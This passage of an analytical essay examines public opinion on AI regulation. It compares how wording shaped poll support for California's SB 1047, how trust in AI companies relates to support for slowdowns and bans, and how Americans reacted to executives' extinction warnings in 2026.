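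A warning could raise both fear and suspicion. Someone might come away from a chief executive's warning thinking that AI is more dangerous than they had realised, and that his company wants to use the danger to get rid of its competitors. That warning would count as a success on the measures in these studies, but as a failure on Soares's account of regulatory capture.

Testing whether blunt wording affects readers' suspicion of an author's motives would not take a very large study. Suppose half the readers of a mild warning suspected its author of serving a company's interests, and only 40 per cent of those who read a blunt version did. An experimenter would need roughly 390 readers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed more people than that in two days.

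## How trust in the speaker and poll wording affect support for AI rules

In late summer 2024, while California was deciding on SB 1047, polls put voter support for the bill as high as 78 per cent and as low as 28 per cent, depending on how pollsters described it. The most favourable description omitted the cost to small firms, while the least favourable omitted the dangers that had prompted the bill. These polls come closest to measuring how much the lock-in argument changes public support, although nobody designed them to do so.

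### Four descriptions of one bill

Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported the lowest support. His firm, Bold Decision, surveyed 1,005 likely California voters online from 9 to 12 August. He names no sponsor in his memo, but The American Prospect attributed the poll to the California Chamber of Commerce, which was promoting the poll just before the legislature's final votes. Respondents first read that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following orders from "state bureaucrats". After that, 28 per cent supported the bill, 46 per cent opposed it and 26 per cent were neutral.

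The bill's $100 million threshold for training costs meant that hardly any small start-up could have faced such a fine. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Chamber representative told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill's text on penalties.

Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), by contrast, used wording that favoured the bill. The organisation co-sponsored the bill and hired YouGov to survey 1,136 registered voters nationwide from 11 to 13 September. Respondents read that companies would have to test their most powerful systems and add reasonable safeguards if a system could, for example, help create biological weapons. The question mentioned no objection to the bill, and 78 per cent supported it. A second question, on whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject the bill,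 did not offer "not sure" as an answer. It produced the 80 per cent figure in the title of the organisation's press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that uses polling to press politicians for AI rules, gave 1,000 Californians arguments for and against the bill in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) on 9 July. It told them that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents accused supporters of fear-mongering and worried that such laws would "hit small AI developers and open source developers hardest". Of those polled, 59 per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it.

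After complaints about its earlier polls, AIPI agreed the wording of a new poll on SB 1047 with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written by a supporter of the bill, calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents in a dispute design a test together. In AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 1,018 likely voters in California read the safety argument for the bill and its opponents' warning that it might leave power over AI in fewer hands, mainly because open-source projects would suffer. Of these voters, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it.

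| Poll (2024) | Who answered | Safety case in the question | Argument about competition or small firms | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered US voters | Yes | None | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | 1,018 likely Californian voters | Yes | The bill could centralise power and harm open-source AI | 62% | 25% |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | Yes | Such laws may hit small and open-source developers hardest | 59% | 20% |
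| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely Californian voters | No | Small start-ups could pay tens of millions in fines | 28% | 46% |

The 50-point range suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion and were judging the description they were given. The two AIPI polls are the most useful for assessing the lock-in charge. About three in five people still supported the bill when they read the argument about small or open-source developers together with the safety case.

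It is harder to tell how much the lock-in argument reduced support. Support was 16 points lower in the jointly worded poll than in the one with no opposing argument, but the jointly worded poll also covered only California and described the bill differently. Support varied by 11 points even across AIPI's own polls, from 59 per cent in July to 65 in early August and 70 later that month. In the July survey, AIPI asked the same group of people about individual provisions without counterarguments and about the whole bill with them. Opposition ranged from 5 to 13 per cent for the provisions and was 20 per cent for the bill. Some of the extra opponents may have been responding to the charge of fear-mongering or the warning that companies would leave the state, rather than to the lock-in argument.

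The jointly worded poll also asked voters which danger worried them more. Bad actors using AI were the greater worry for 54 per cent, while 31 per cent chose the concentration of power in large technology companies and closed models. Critics of large developers could appeal to this second group, which is sizeable, but its members would not necessarily all oppose a safety law. A voter might want one precisely because a few companies have so much power.

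### When the question named names

AIPI and Ball later told the same respondents that the bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large trade union, and that its critics included Nancy Pelosi, the mayor of San Francisco, academics, start-ups and investors. Forty-eight per cent sided with the supporters and 33 per cent with the critics, compared with 54 and 28 per cent when they had weighed only the arguments.

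Agreement with the bill's supporters dropped from 61 to 50 per cent among Democrats, but went from 46 to 47 per cent among Republicans. Democrats may have followed Pelosi or reacted against Musk. But the question with the names also added arguments about vague language and the burden on start-ups, so the names may not account for the whole drop. AIPI's account doesn't list OpenAI, Google or Meta among the critics. Voters who worried that the bill would protect large developers might have wanted to know that those companies opposed it.

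A month earlier, AIPI had asked about Anthropic's proposed changes to the bill. In AIPI's *Poll* of 4 and 5 August, 69 per cent of 1,000 Californian voters wanted the law to enforce safety standards before harm occurred, while only 17 per cent preferred Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable after a catastrophe. AIPI's director said that voters were rejecting Anthropic's attempts to "water it down", but they may simply have preferred prevention, and it is unclear from the announcement whether they knew that the proposal came from Anthropic.

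### Distrust of companies and demand for rules

People who distrust AI companies tend to want more restrictions on AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which questioned 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. They measured trust in the industry by asking whether people trusted the companies, whether they thought the makers of large language models put safety over profits, and whether they thought an AI's creators could control all its current and future versions. Trust averaged 3.34 on a scale from 1 to 7.

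Bullock and colleagues then compared people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in government and in AI systems. Among people whose trust in the companies was one standard deviation higher, support was 0.27 standard deviations lower for a slowdown in AI development and 0.11 lower for bans on the most advanced AI. Higher trust in government was associated with 0.23 more support for a slowdown and 0.20 more for bans.

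People who trusted AI companies tended to see less danger from AI, and much of the link between that trust and lower support for restrictions seems to reflect this. When Bullock and colleagues added a measure of perceived risk, the link between company trust and support for a slowdown shrank from −0.27 to −0.14, and the link with support for bans was no longer significant. The measure was based on four questions, including whether AI was likely to cause human extinction.

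The charge that extinction warnings serve large developers could lower or raise support for rules. A voter who becomes convinced that Anthropic talks about extinction only to hamper its competitors may dismiss the warning, worry less about AI and see less need for rules. She may instead decide that a company willing to frighten people for profit needs closer supervision.

If we treat the AIMS results as cause and effect, they give a rough idea of how distrust of the companies and fear of AI balance out. If a voter's trust in the companies falls by one standard deviation and her fear of AI stays the same, her support for a slowdown rises by 0.14. Perceived risk has a weight of 0.49, so her fear would have to fall by about 0.29 standard deviations to cancel that rise. Distrust makes no clear difference to support for bans when fear stays the same, so discrediting the warning would mostly reduce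 that support. Critics who persuade the public that companies are lying about extinction might therefore weaken support for a ban while leaving people still wanting to restrain the companies.

An accusation of regulatory capture can also lower trust in the government that would enforce the rules. If trust in companies and trust in government both fell by one standard deviation, the first change would raise support for a slowdown by 0.27 and the second would lower it by 0.23, so they would almost cancel before accounting for fear. But Bullock and colleagues' measure of trust in government partly reflects whether people think governments have the power to regulate AI. When they used only the direct question about trust, the rise was 0.21 and the fall was 0.09.

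Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed and below the global average of 54 per cent. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found little confidence in either party to manage AI. Even so, Stanford HAI reports that 41 per cent of Americans think federal regulation will not go far enough, more than the share who worry that it will go too far.

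These calculations rest on a survey that can't establish causes. Fear of AI may lead people to distrust the companies, rather than the reverse. Part of the link also comes from overlap between the questions, because doubting that developers can control future AI already implies seeing a risk. The survey asked about slowing or banning AI, not about rules that the companies had requested. Someone who distrusts Google may want to slow AI down and still oppose a licensing scheme that Google supports.

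### When the company is the one giving the warning

Bullock and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who distrusted the energy industry were more willing to regulate fossil fuels. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* points to the demand for stricter banking rules after 2008 and Germany's closure of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima disaster, and predicts that distrust of AI companies could have a similar result.

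Energy companies and banks usually told the public that their business was safe, so people who stopped believing them had more reason to worry. People who disbelieve an extinction warning from the head of an AI company, however, have less reason to worry. Research on distrusted reassurances therefore can't show how the public reacts to a distrusted warning. It is a better guide to how people react when the same executive promises that his company can be trusted to build the technology anyway.

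### What Americans feared and whom they trusted in 2026

Trust in business was low before the warnings of September 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent, roughly the same as in 2023. Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, which include banks and supermarkets as well as AI developers. Adults under 30 were the most negative on both questions, with 20 per cent trusting businesses and 47 per cent seeing more harm than good.

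Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary with the wording of the question, as support for SB 1047 did. The lowest of four recent figures comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The highest is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which measured concern. The other two come from a Public First survey of 2,064 adults for Politico, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and a survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

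| Poll (2026) | When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May to 3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | Reported in October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico and Public First (The Blaze) | 13 to 15 September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
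| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could truthfully say that it is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that they are concerned, so an advocate who quotes 73 per cent and a sceptic who quotes 27 may be describing the same public. The figures also don't rise or fall consistently over time, so they don't show how much the September warnings changed opinion.

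Only 6 per cent of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Subtracting them from the 27 per cent who thought extinction likely leaves about 2 per cent who also ranked AI that high. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two did not expect extinction, though rounding makes this estimate imprecise. Jain's title says that the 25 per cent "don't care". That goes too far, because they may care but rank other issues higher. Still, a senator who sees these numbers has little reason to fear losing votes over extinction.

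The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, eight days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. Sixty-nine per cent had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Seventy-three per cent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought a slowdown would be good, while 13 per cent thought it would be bad. Most also wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll in the same week, also found that people doubted the companies would manage AI responsibly on their own.

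Widespread distrust of the companies evidently did not stop people from supporting something the companies' leaders had just requested. It is less clear whether the request itself increased support, because many people already wanted a slowdown. In August 2026, JUST Capital, a non-profit that ranks companies on their conduct, found that 72 per cent of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully.

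The same survey gives critics some evidence that caution could be good for business. Fifty-five per cent of Americans, and 72 per cent of people who used AI every day, said that a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. If caution makes the industry's best customers trust a company more, that company might profit from calling for a slowdown, much as Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook suspected. But these respondents were imagining an actual slowdown, and they might think less of a company that called for one and still released its next model on schedule.

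Political allegiance may affect whose warnings people believe. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026 this concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. President Trump and David Sacks had told conservatives that the warnings were a hoax or a scheme, which could have prevented or limited a rise among them. But Gallup found that Republicans were the most willing to trust businesses with AI, and in the AIMS survey people with such trust tended to be less afraid of AI even before Trump returned to office.

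In the questions described here, pollsters never ask whether company heads mean what they say about extinction. YouGov's daily question for 13 November 2026, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies*, comes closer, but people can answer "untrustworthy" for opposite reasons. One person may expect Sam Altman to hide dangers from the public, and so suspect that the truth is worse than his warnings, while another may expect him to exaggerate and suspect that it is better. Pollsters would have to ask respondents which they mean.

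An experiment could show readers the same warning, randomly attributed to a chief executive, a professor or a former employee who gave up shares. It would need to ask them how dangerous they think AI is and, separately, how strictly they want the government to regulate its developers. If attributing the warning to the chief executive lowered the first answer and raised the second, the charge of self-interest would be weakening belief in the danger while increasing support for rules on large developers.
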